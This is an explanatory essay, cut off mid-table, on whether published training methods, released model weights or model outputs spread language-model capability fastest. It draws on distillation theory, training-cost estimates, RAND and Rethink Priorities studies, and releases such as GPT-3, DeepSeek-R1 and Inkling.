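# Published methods, released weights or model outputs: which part of an AI release spreads capability fastest

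## What a model release contains

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. When a company, university or non-profit institute releases a new model, others learn from it. Some read the paper on how the developer trained it. Others download the model, or train their own model on text it writes. *Capability diffusion* is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first had it to others who can use it or build it themselves.

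A developer can open some of these routes and keep others closed. Many publish a model and its design but withhold the training data. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which components it combines. To judge which component speeds up other developers most, one has to know how developers make a model and what work each component saves.

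### How developers make a language model

Everything a model has learned is stored in its *weights*, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. The first and usually largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

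In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model then learns to imitate example answers, again by predicting the next token. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* needs no example answers to imitate. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the result with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Developers use this stage mainly for models that write out step-by-step working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer.

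In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions from this whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the team added preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for the later stages. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

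That sum pays for one run of a recipe the team already had, and finding the recipe cost far more. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the Olmo 3 family, excluding the generation of artificial training data. Experiments, comparisons and failed runs used 82.2% of those hours. Their share was 68.5% in pretraining and above 91% in every later stage. The pattern is similar at commercial developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 10–23% of what three major AI companies spent on *compute*, the calculation used to build and run models. These figures measure spending, and Epoch AI, the research institute that published them, cautions that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the share of actual calculation may differ.

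A published recipe might spare a newcomer some but not all of this search. Ettinger and colleagues had to repeat their later stages with different settings because the best settings depend on the base model.

### Four things others can learn from

Every model release reveals at least that the result is possible, which can be all a rival with idle capacity needs. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) and eight similar models, ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most accelerated diffusion, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. On this account, Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers but lacked the conviction that such models were worth building. The ranking rests on one researcher's reading of nine cases, and it has little bearing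 on groups without the chips, which cannot act on the news alone.

The *method* is the published account of how the developer made the model: its architecture, training settings, data recipe and algorithms, sometimes with code. The reader must bring compute, data and people who can make a large training run work. Rethink Priorities estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more. Accounts also vary in how much they tell. The papers and summary sheets that companies issue with their models are typically too thin for anyone to replicate the model from them, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). (*Replication* here means training a new model, with one's own compute and data, to match a published result.)

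A recipient of the weights gets a trained model that is ready to run, without having to supply the compute used to train it. They need chips to run it and, if they want to change its behaviour, some example data and a comparatively small amount of further training. The weights do not give them a way to train another such model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades releases by completeness, treats weights, architecture and light documentation as enough to study, modify and build on a model, but not to reproduce it.

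*Outputs* are the text a model writes, including any reasoning trace the developer leaves visible. They supply worked examples that are slow and expensive to write by hand. The recipient still needs a model to train, chips to train it on, and judgement about which prompts to send and which answers to keep. The need for judgement is easy to underrate. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, researchers have often found that text from a particular stronger model made the learner worse, for reasons they did not foresee.

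### Distillation in the strict and the loose sense

Training one model on the outputs of another goes by the name of *distillation*, but the word began with a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a large one, the teacher. A network turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities by

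$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where a temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution. The flattening brings out information that sits in the very small numbers. An image classifier will hardly ever take a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely still to take it for a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits the small network made 146 test errors when it learned alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities. The teacher made 67.

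For language models the matching happens at every token. In the form given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a student with weights $\theta$ minimises

$$\sum_t D\left(q^{\tau}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token given the text so far, $p_\theta$ is the student's, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. Someone who has only the teacher's text does not know $q$. They know one token drawn from it. The target collapses onto that token, the sum becomes $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

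Most people now use "distillation" in this loose sense. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described one common use of distillation as a way to create synthetic training data, somewhat different from the 2015 technique. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* defines synthetic data as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model, which includes existing text that a model has cleaned or rewritten.

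In one comparison, a method that used only a teacher model's text improved a student model more than matching the teacher's probabilities did. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a student with 4 billion weights on four sets of competition mathematics, where it initially averaged 15.6% against the teacher's 56.5%. Imitating the teacher's stored answers raised the student's score to 17.3%, and matching the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%. A newer text-only method, which builds a scoring rubric from several teacher answers, raised it to 45.9%. The paper introduced that method itself, and these results cover only one student. Some of the 15-point gap between imitation and probability matching may also come from a difference in training, because the probability-matching student trained on its own attempts while the imitating student trained on fixed answers.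 Still, a developer who hides probabilities and sells text should not assume that the text is weak training material.

### How the parts contain one another

Anyone with a model's weights can generate as many outputs as their chips allow, and no supplier can cut them off. They can also read the probabilities at every step, so they can do distillation in the strict sense. Researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, the student model learns from text alone. A customer of a paid interface normally has black-box access, and *SODA* (2026) gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples. Often the customer doesn't see all the text, since OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces by default and Google began hiding Gemini's, as Interconnects recounts.

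A model's weights can generate its outputs, but no amount of output text provides the weights. Training on that text may still produce a student model that behaves much like the original. Weights reveal part of the method, because running a model requires knowing its architecture, but they leave out the data recipe and the training settings, which took the most searching to find. A complete published method produces no model until someone pays for a training run, and that model belongs to whoever paid.

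### Kinds of spread, and how to measure them

People who disagree about how capability spreads are often counting different achievements. One is running a released model or adapting it by further training, which produces a *derivative*. Another is training a cheaper model that comes close to the original, commonly by distillation. The hardest is training an independent model that equals or surpasses the original. A university group may be able to produce a derivative in a week but have no prospect of training an independent model.

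Building a model can be much harder than running one, as GPT-3 shows. Rethink Priorities estimated that by late 2022, after other developers had released the weights of comparable models, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run one on their own set-up. According to the same study, the only known builders of such models in the two years after GPT-3 appeared were companies with a machine-learning business and more than $10 million in capital, sometimes with academic or state partners.

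The number of actors able to do something is thus one measure of diffusion. Another is time. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but it took 23 months for an openly released model, Meta's OPT-175B, to match GPT-3. A third is cost, which Rethink Priorities put at about $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and $1.7 million for OPT-175B's. Much of that drop can't be attributed to anything OpenAI published, because Meta trained on chips up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's.

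Measuring a model's distance from the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given time, accounts for the leaders' continued progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on the institute's general capability index since January 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because the distance varies by capability, a claim that a release closed the gap is only clear if it specifies the capability.

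### What one part contributes

The contribution of a part is the time others would need without it minus the time they need with it. If $T(R)$ is the time a given developer needs when the set of parts $R$ is public, then the contribution of a further part $x$ is

$$C(x \mid R) = T(R) - T(R \cup \{x\})$$

An estimate of this type has to specify both the developer and $R$. Rethink Priorities estimated that if the relevant papers had stayed unpublished, another developer would have either built a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it (regularities that predict how models improve with size) about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. The interval is wide because nobody can observe what would have happened if the papers had stayed private.

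Even if we knew every $T$ exactly, the contributions would not necessarily add up. For example, two hypothetical laboratories might each want a model that reasons well.

Suppose Laboratory A has a good base model. It could reproduce the released capability in four months by following a published reinforcement-learning method or by imitating another model's reasoning traces, and doing both would be no faster. Without either, it would need twelve months. Laboratory B has neither a base model nor a method. Making its own base model would take 24 months, and so would finding its own method. It could do both at the same time, but would then need another six months to apply the method to the model.

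| Months needed (invented figures) | Neither part | Method only | Other part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (other part: reasoning traces) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B (other part: a base model's weights) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

With both parts public, removing either one adds no time for A, so each contributes zero even though together they save eight months. For B, removing either one adds 24 months, so the two contributions sum to 48 months, although the total saving is 24.

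*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects cases with the same structure. If ten people could each replicate GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and all ten do, no single person makes a difference because the other nine would have done it anyway. Sempere instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. For the invented laboratories, this credits each part of the release with saving four months for A and twelve for B, and the credits now add up to the total time saved.

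This is a reasonable way to divide credit after the fact. It is less useful to a developer who has already published the paper and must decide about the weights. That developer needs $C(\text{weights} \mid \text{method})$, and an average that includes orders of release that can no longer happen will mislead. People who claim that "the weights did it" or "the paper did it" often confuse the two quantities. Three releases come close to separating them: GPT-2, whose paper came out before its full weights; LLaMA (Meta, 2023), whose weights spread soon after the paper; and DeepSeek-R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025), which made a training method and visible reasoning traces public at the same time.

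## The case that published methods matter most

Someone who obtains a model's weights has only that model, while someone who learns a better training method can use it on every model they build afterwards, at whatever size they can afford. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the benefit of having a method a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. An outsider who had learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

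The RAND report deals with theft and leaks and takes no position on what developers should publish. Its reasoning still applies to publication, which gives everyone what a thief would have gained alone. Methods also spread easily. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but people can explain some of the most valuable ideas in a conversation. The report gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

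### What a method saves

Researchers usually measure a method by the compute it saves. A developer's *effective compute* is

$$E = A \times C$$

where $C$ is the compute the developer spends and $A$ is the efficiency of their methods relative to some reference year. Doubling $A$ gives them the model that would otherwise have taken twice the compute. If $A$ grows by a factor $g$ every year, and the original result took compute $C_0$, then matching it $t$ years later takes

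$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a gain in compute efficiency of about threefold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer can match a two-year-old result with about a ninth of the compute.

Released weights save their recipient the whole cost of training one model but barely reduce the cost of training the next, while a published method saves a fraction of the cost of each model trained with it. The RAND report puts the growth of training compute for frontier models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a method that cuts compute by a third would save, on next year's model alone, five thirds of the compute used to train this year's. This favours methods only for developers who will train next year's model. Weights are worth far more to a hospital or university that never trains a large model, because it has no training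 compute to save.

The formula also leaves out who knows the method. Each developer has their own $A$, and one who learns only from papers gains only from the improvements others publish. Publication could therefore have contributed at most the industry-wide threefold yearly gain, unless outsiders were finding the same improvements themselves.

Some evidence suggests that a few published ideas account for most of the gain in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Extended to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two published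 ideas, the transformer itself and a 2022 DeepMind finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. But Gundlach's largest runs used about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

If the gain does grow with scale, a published method most helps the developers with the most chips. It also saves them most of the compute needed to develop and validate the method themselves. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute for this work, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions.

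### How fast the cost falls, and why estimates differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which covers only pretraining. Most later estimates are higher. The highest is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He estimated that required compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

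| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Compute to match a two-year-old result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1/9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1/36 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10× | 1/100 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1/256 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1/3,600 |

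The last column applies the formula above to each rate and shows how much the result depends on which rate is used. All the intervals are wide. For the 2024 estimate, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. After weighing his result against earlier work, Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Scher grouped models by their score on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten tests. For each score level, he kept the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them over time, whose slope is the rate of catch-up. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At his 60-fold trend, that fall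 would take about seven months.

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how far better algorithms push the frontier when compute stays fixed. Scher measured *catch-up*, the fall in the cost of a capability that some model already has. A developer who is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate left out models they believed were distilled, while Scher kept them in, reasoning that developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. Catch-up is the better measure of diffusion, but it combines the effects of methods and outputs, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of published methods.

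The estimates may also include gains that come from data rather than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared nearly six years apart, look fairly similar as algorithms, yet a gain of ten times a year would make the later one a million times more efficient. Epoch AI attributes this to developers now training on filtered, targeted and often synthetic text, with scale-dependent gains making up some of the rest. A published data recipe spreads like any other method, but developers withhold data more often than anything else. To the extent that data drove the gains, fewer of them reached outsiders through papers.

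The MIRI figure also has problems. The slopes at different score levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two models with inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reports in the discussion under the full version of the post that he removed them and still got 44 times for the weighted mean and 16 for the median, and Shah withdrew that objection. Other objections remained. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. Their forecasts of how far the compute for one score level would fall in a year implied about 13 times for Shah and 20 for Scher. The median of 16 lies between them and is safer to use than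 the 60 in the title.

### Cottier's study of GPT-3-like models

In the Rethink Priorities case studies of nine models, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much time each published item saved particular developers, which trends in compute can't show. He called a model GPT-3-like if it was trained to predict text, took at least $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and used all its weights for every token. Seven of the nine met that definition. Between April and August 2022 he spent about 500 hours on the research, drawing on public sources, his own reasoning, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. For each item, he asked how much longer a project would have taken without it, or how much sooner it would have finished with it.

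| Item | Who would benefit | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of total compute | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training code (unpublished) | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (unpublished) | Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (unavailable) | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
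| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM (released 2022) | People improving performance on particular tasks | 2 weeks | 0–2 months |

EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, built GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, as a step towards GPT-3. The team copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier's estimate of the time this saved is rough: two weeks in one part of the study and a month in another. Code would have saved EleutherAI four times as much time as it would have saved Meta, whose engineers could write their own more quickly. Written methods seem to help less skilled teams more, as long as those teams have chips.

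Cottier found little sign that released weights helped the leading laboratories. By the time OPT-175B and BLOOM (a 2022 model from the BigScience collaboration) appeared, Google and DeepMind had already built better models. He thought an earlier release would not have changed much either, because compute and talent limit the training of a new model more than lack of access to an old model's weights does.

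However, his evidence supports the case for methods less strongly than a proponent might hope. He did not think that GPT-3's published details helped Google or DeepMind much, as they needed only the lesson that scaling up works. Proponents can count that lesson as part of the method, since OpenAI had published scaling laws that predicted it. But interest in GPT-3 surged after people began showing online what it could do through OpenAI's paid interface, which they could have done without a published paper.

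The 8% estimate is also less certain than it looks. Cottier began with his own guess that the search for good settings takes 35% of a project's compute. A researcher at an AI company told him it was about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, then halved it because replicators could have started from other published settings. The result is a considered judgment about one kind of disclosure, and other kinds might be worth much more. Cottier estimates that the Chinchilla finding cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of three. Published settings help others copy the model they describe, whereas the Chinchilla finding made every later model cheaper to train. The argument for methods depends mostly on publications like Chinchilla.

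Several things have changed since 2022. Cottier's finding about weights depends on the gap of nearly two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. By 2026 open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, so a company training the next model might now learn something from released weights before they are out of date. Many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so Cottier's definition excludes them. A growing share of the gains also comes after pretraining, from methods such as the reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's R1 paper, which other groups soon reproduced on a small scale. These methods need a good base model, so the paper is of little use to a group without one until someone releases the weights.

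Search may also take more compute now. Experiments and failed runs took up most of the chip-hours for Olmo 3. That total covers more than choosing settings, so it doesn't contradict Cottier's 16%, but it suggests that a full recipe, including the data mixture and the order of the later stages, could now save a replicator much more than 8%. The size of the saving is hard to estimate because some settings have to change with the base model.

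### Published designs in other developers' models

If methods spread, developers should be training their own models using other people's designs. Cottier's cases include clear examples of this. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings, and several developers used Megatron-LM, training software that the chip company Nvidia published in 2019. Meta used it to train OPT-175B from random weights, and other developers did the same for GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

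A more recent candidate is the design of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which parts of each layer consist of many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes V3 as having shared experts that process every token and a trained router that picks 8 of 256 others. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, places V3 on the same main line of design as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's 2025 model Kimi K2. Kimi K2 also activates 8 experts per token, out of 384. It has more weights than V3 (1.04 trillion compared with 671 billion) but uses slightly fewer for each token (32.6 billion compared with 37 billion).

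Kimi K2 and V3 share a design but differ in size, so Moonshot can't have made K2 simply by training V3's weights further. This is the kind of spread we would expect if published methods matter most, in which a second company takes up a design, enlarges it and trains its own model.

But the survey compares designs, and a resemblance doesn't prove that Moonshot took its design from DeepSeek. Both companies could draw on earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, and according to the survey, the three models differ in how they balance work among experts. DeepSeek also released V3's weights, which reveal the architecture, so the paper's description of it added only convenience and some explanation. Only the paper could supply the training procedure, and a table of expert counts can't show whether Moonshot used it.

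### Aschenbrenner's argument about secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should worry about the theft of algorithmic secrets sooner than the theft of weights. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for the Chinese government, because the model would become outdated, whereas the recipe for the next model could be used to build its successors. He expected algorithmic efficiency to improve roughly threefold a year, with further gains from techniques that draw more out of a trained model. Over the years he thought remained before human-level AI, that would make the secrets worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He reckoned that American export controls on chips, by comparison, raised compute costs for Chinese laboratories perhaps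 threefold.

His second reason doesn't depend on efficiency. Developers were running out of new text to train on, and he thought that adding compute to existing methods would soon stop helping. Whoever found a way past this limit, probably through reinforcement learning and synthetic data, would have a method that no number of chips could replace.

Aschenbrenner, writing about theft, argued that open models were fairly good because companies had published everything until a couple of years earlier, including the transformer, the Chinchilla result and mixture-of-experts designs. Because the leading companies had since stopped publishing, he expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked.

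A gap of about four months between open and closed models in 2026 is hard to reconcile with that forecast. Someone who shares his view could answer that the secrets did leak, which outsiders cannot check. They could also answer that developers such as DeepSeek kept publishing, or that others rediscovered the secrets. RAND lists an insight's "shelf life" among the factors in its value, meaning both how long it stays useful and how long others need to find it themselves, and notes that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. Short shelf lives would explain the small gap, but they would also reduce what any single publication contributes.

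Aschenbrenner limited the argument to the near term. He wrote that once a model can do AI research, its weights become more valuable than methods, because whoever steals them can use the model to find new methods. On his view, methods matter more than weights only while people, or models that outsiders cannot obtain, make the discoveries.

### What a recipe is worth without compute and skill

The obvious objection is that a training recipe is only valuable to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede about stolen recipes. The GPT-3 cases support this. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings in May 2020, but Cottier knew of only one explicit replication that had succeeded by late 2022. EleutherAI had the same paper as Meta but never reached GPT-3's size. Even Meta seems to have needed a lot of trial and error,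 since Cottier estimated that OPT-175B's total compute cost $6 million, over three times the cost of its final run.

The formula for effective compute gives proponents a partial answer. A published method reduces the compute needed, so some developers who could not use last year's recipe can use this year's. More compute can also partly make up for less skill, and vice versa. Cottier estimated that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough, because they could pay for more failed attempts. A threefold saving from a better method would make the smaller budget equivalent to $6 million, more than half of the larger one. The RAND authors add that someone who still can't use a stolen insight can sell it to someone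 who can.

The case for published methods holds for developers who already have the chips and staff to use them, or nearly do. A method can contribute a lot to their work, and it does so again with every model they build. It contributes almost nothing to everyone else until somebody funds the compute. Whether methods spread capability fastest depends on whether one measures how many people can use a capability or how many developers can build and improve on it.

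Cottier ranked five items by the potential harm of publishing them, from most to least: algorithmic insights, training data, trained models, software tools and training code. He advised the leading developers to discuss privately which insights to hold back, to keep large new datasets closed, and to spend more on security. He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, and he thought both delays probably slowed others. Even so, he considered compute the best input to control, because it is easier to govern than ideas.

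Aschenbrenner went further and called for vetting and monitoring the few dozen people at each laboratory who know a breakthrough's details, and eventually for security that only a government can provide. He accepted that this would slow American research, but thought keeping the secrets was worth losing a tenth of the speed.

Keeping methods secret also has disadvantages for the developer. Cottier suspected that companies publish their methods largely because doing so makes their results credible and attracts researchers, who want their work to be seen. He estimated only about a 20% chance per year, with an interval from 1% to 50%, that private discussions among the leading developers would keep even one insight as important as Chinchilla unpublished.

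## The case that released weights matter most

Released weights, unlike a published method, help people who can't pay for a training run, because the developer has already paid for it. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of the developer's compute, data and failed experiments for the price of an internet connection and some storage, and the developer cannot take the copy back. People who think weights spread capability fastest point to how much this saves and how many people it reaches.

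### Training DeepSeek-R1 compared with downloading it

DeepSeek made R1, its reasoning model, by training its earlier model V3 further, and released the weights of both. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that simplifies to

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{s \times 3600} \times p$$

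where $s$ is the number of FLOP a chip actually performs per second and $p$ is the price of a chip-hour. If $s$ is $4 \times 10^{14}$, R1 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

The assumed speed is slightly too high. From DeepSeek's published figures, Epoch AI calculated that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That implies about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each chip, which would raise R1's estimated cost to $6.5 million. The price of chips affects the estimate more. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip, which puts the cost between $4.2 million and $8.3 million.

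Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* reported a much lower figure, $294,000 using 512 chips, from DeepSeek's paper in the journal *Nature*. That sum covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1. Someone with both the method and V3's weights would pay roughly that much to repeat the step. Without the weights, they would first have to train a model like V3, which costs about 19 times as much.

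These figures exclude research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek left earlier experiments out of the cost it reported for V3. If final runs take the same share of compute at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu studied (10–23%), the full compute bill was four to ten times the reported cost. Willison notes in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are also free to download, took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, or about $61 million at $2 an hour.

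Running a finished model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, someone could generate about 1.1 trillion tokens for the cost of R1's final training.

| Expense | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| R1's final training, including V3 | $5.6 million |
| The same with experiments and failed runs | $24–56 million |
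| Only the step from V3 to R1 | $294,000 |
| Renting 16 chips for a year to run R1 | $280,000 |
| Generating a billion tokens at RAND's rate | under $5,000 |

R1's weights are free to download, but running the model is expensive. It has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each will not fit in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips, so the table's rental figure assumes 16 chips running all year at $2 an hour. A university department could pay that, but few individuals could. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 open language models and found that the smaller ones, with fewer than 10 billion weights, accounted for about three quarters of all downloads.

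Changing a model's behaviour can also be quick. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines had its new model, Inkling, write and run a job to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". This took about 27 minutes. The change was trivial compared with a new capability, but nobody could have trained the model, which has 975 billion weights, from scratch in anything like that time.

### RAND's argument for guarding weights

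The 2024 report, like the later RAND report on algorithmic insights, is about theft. Its team interviewed 32 experts and chose weights as the part of an AI system to protect first.

One argument is that weights combine everything that is hard to obtain. To reproduce GPT-4, a thief would need thousands of chip-years of compute, a huge dataset and the developer's training techniques. With stolen weights, the thief would need only the architecture and enough compute to run the model. The architecture is a small obstacle, because it is easier to steal than the weights and a thief might infer it from the weights' structure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who rate methods above weights in some respects, agree that weights give their holder a usable capability immediately, without further research.

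The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than methods. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and most staff who use them never need to read the whole file, so a company can keep them behind a narrow interface. This affects how much a release contributes, though it doesn't show that weights are more valuable. If a method is going to leak anyway, publishing it saves other developers little time. Weights usually stay with the developer until it releases them or someone steals them, so releasing them changes more.

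Releasing weights is also irreversible, because a company can't withdraw a file from someone else's computer the way it can withdraw a paid service from a customer who misuses it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once the model is public.

### How weights bring outputs and methods with them

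Proponents also argue that releasing weights opens the other two routes as well, a claim that is strongest for outputs. A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse to serve rivals who want training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic banned accounts and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it caught distilling its models, and made the models summarise their reasoning so that it would be less useful for training. Some developers got round such limits by buying logs of other people's conversations. Anyone who runs released weights on their own chips can collect outputs without facing these limits.

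Developers who use released weights may also have legal permission that they would not get elsewhere. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines was free to learn from a Chinese open model for Inkling, whereas the same use of GPT or Claude outputs is prohibited.

Inkling is a good case because its developer, Thinking Machines, has described what it took from others. The company pretrained the model itself, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It says the mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, which confirms that a published design spread, something the similarity between Kimi K2 and V3 could not establish. After pretraining, the company ran a first round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in early 2026. It then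 used reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

We can't judge how much the fine-tuning on other models' text contributed from the small fraction of compute it took. A short stage that teaches a model a sensible way to work through problems could save a lot of trial and error later. Thinking Machines did not publish a comparison with a version that skipped the stage, so nobody outside the company can measure the saving. Moonshot could also have sold the same text through a paid interface without releasing weights. Releasing the weights freed users from a seller's limits, and the licence let them train on the text.

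The claim is weaker for methods. Weights leave out the training recipe, so they mainly give people a base model on which to try published methods. Lockwood, in his notes on R1, quotes a developer who turned a Llama model with a billion weights into a reasoning model for under $100. Without Meta's weights, that developer would have had no model to apply the published method to. Groups that reproduced R1 on a small scale usually started from Qwen models for the same reason.

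Releasing a model's weights can have effects long after publication, because the weights become more useful each time someone publishes a better way to train the model further. Methods applied after pretraining are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these methods could let small teams, or even individuals, raise the capabilities of public base models.

### How much people build on released weights

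The best evidence of how widely people use weights comes from Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open models. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model it started from, and Lambert and Brand used these tags to count derivatives. They left out models with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage an existing model for use on personal computers. They report each model family's monthly share of new derivatives, and the leading families changed quickly.

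| Model family | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57% in December 2023 | at most 4% |
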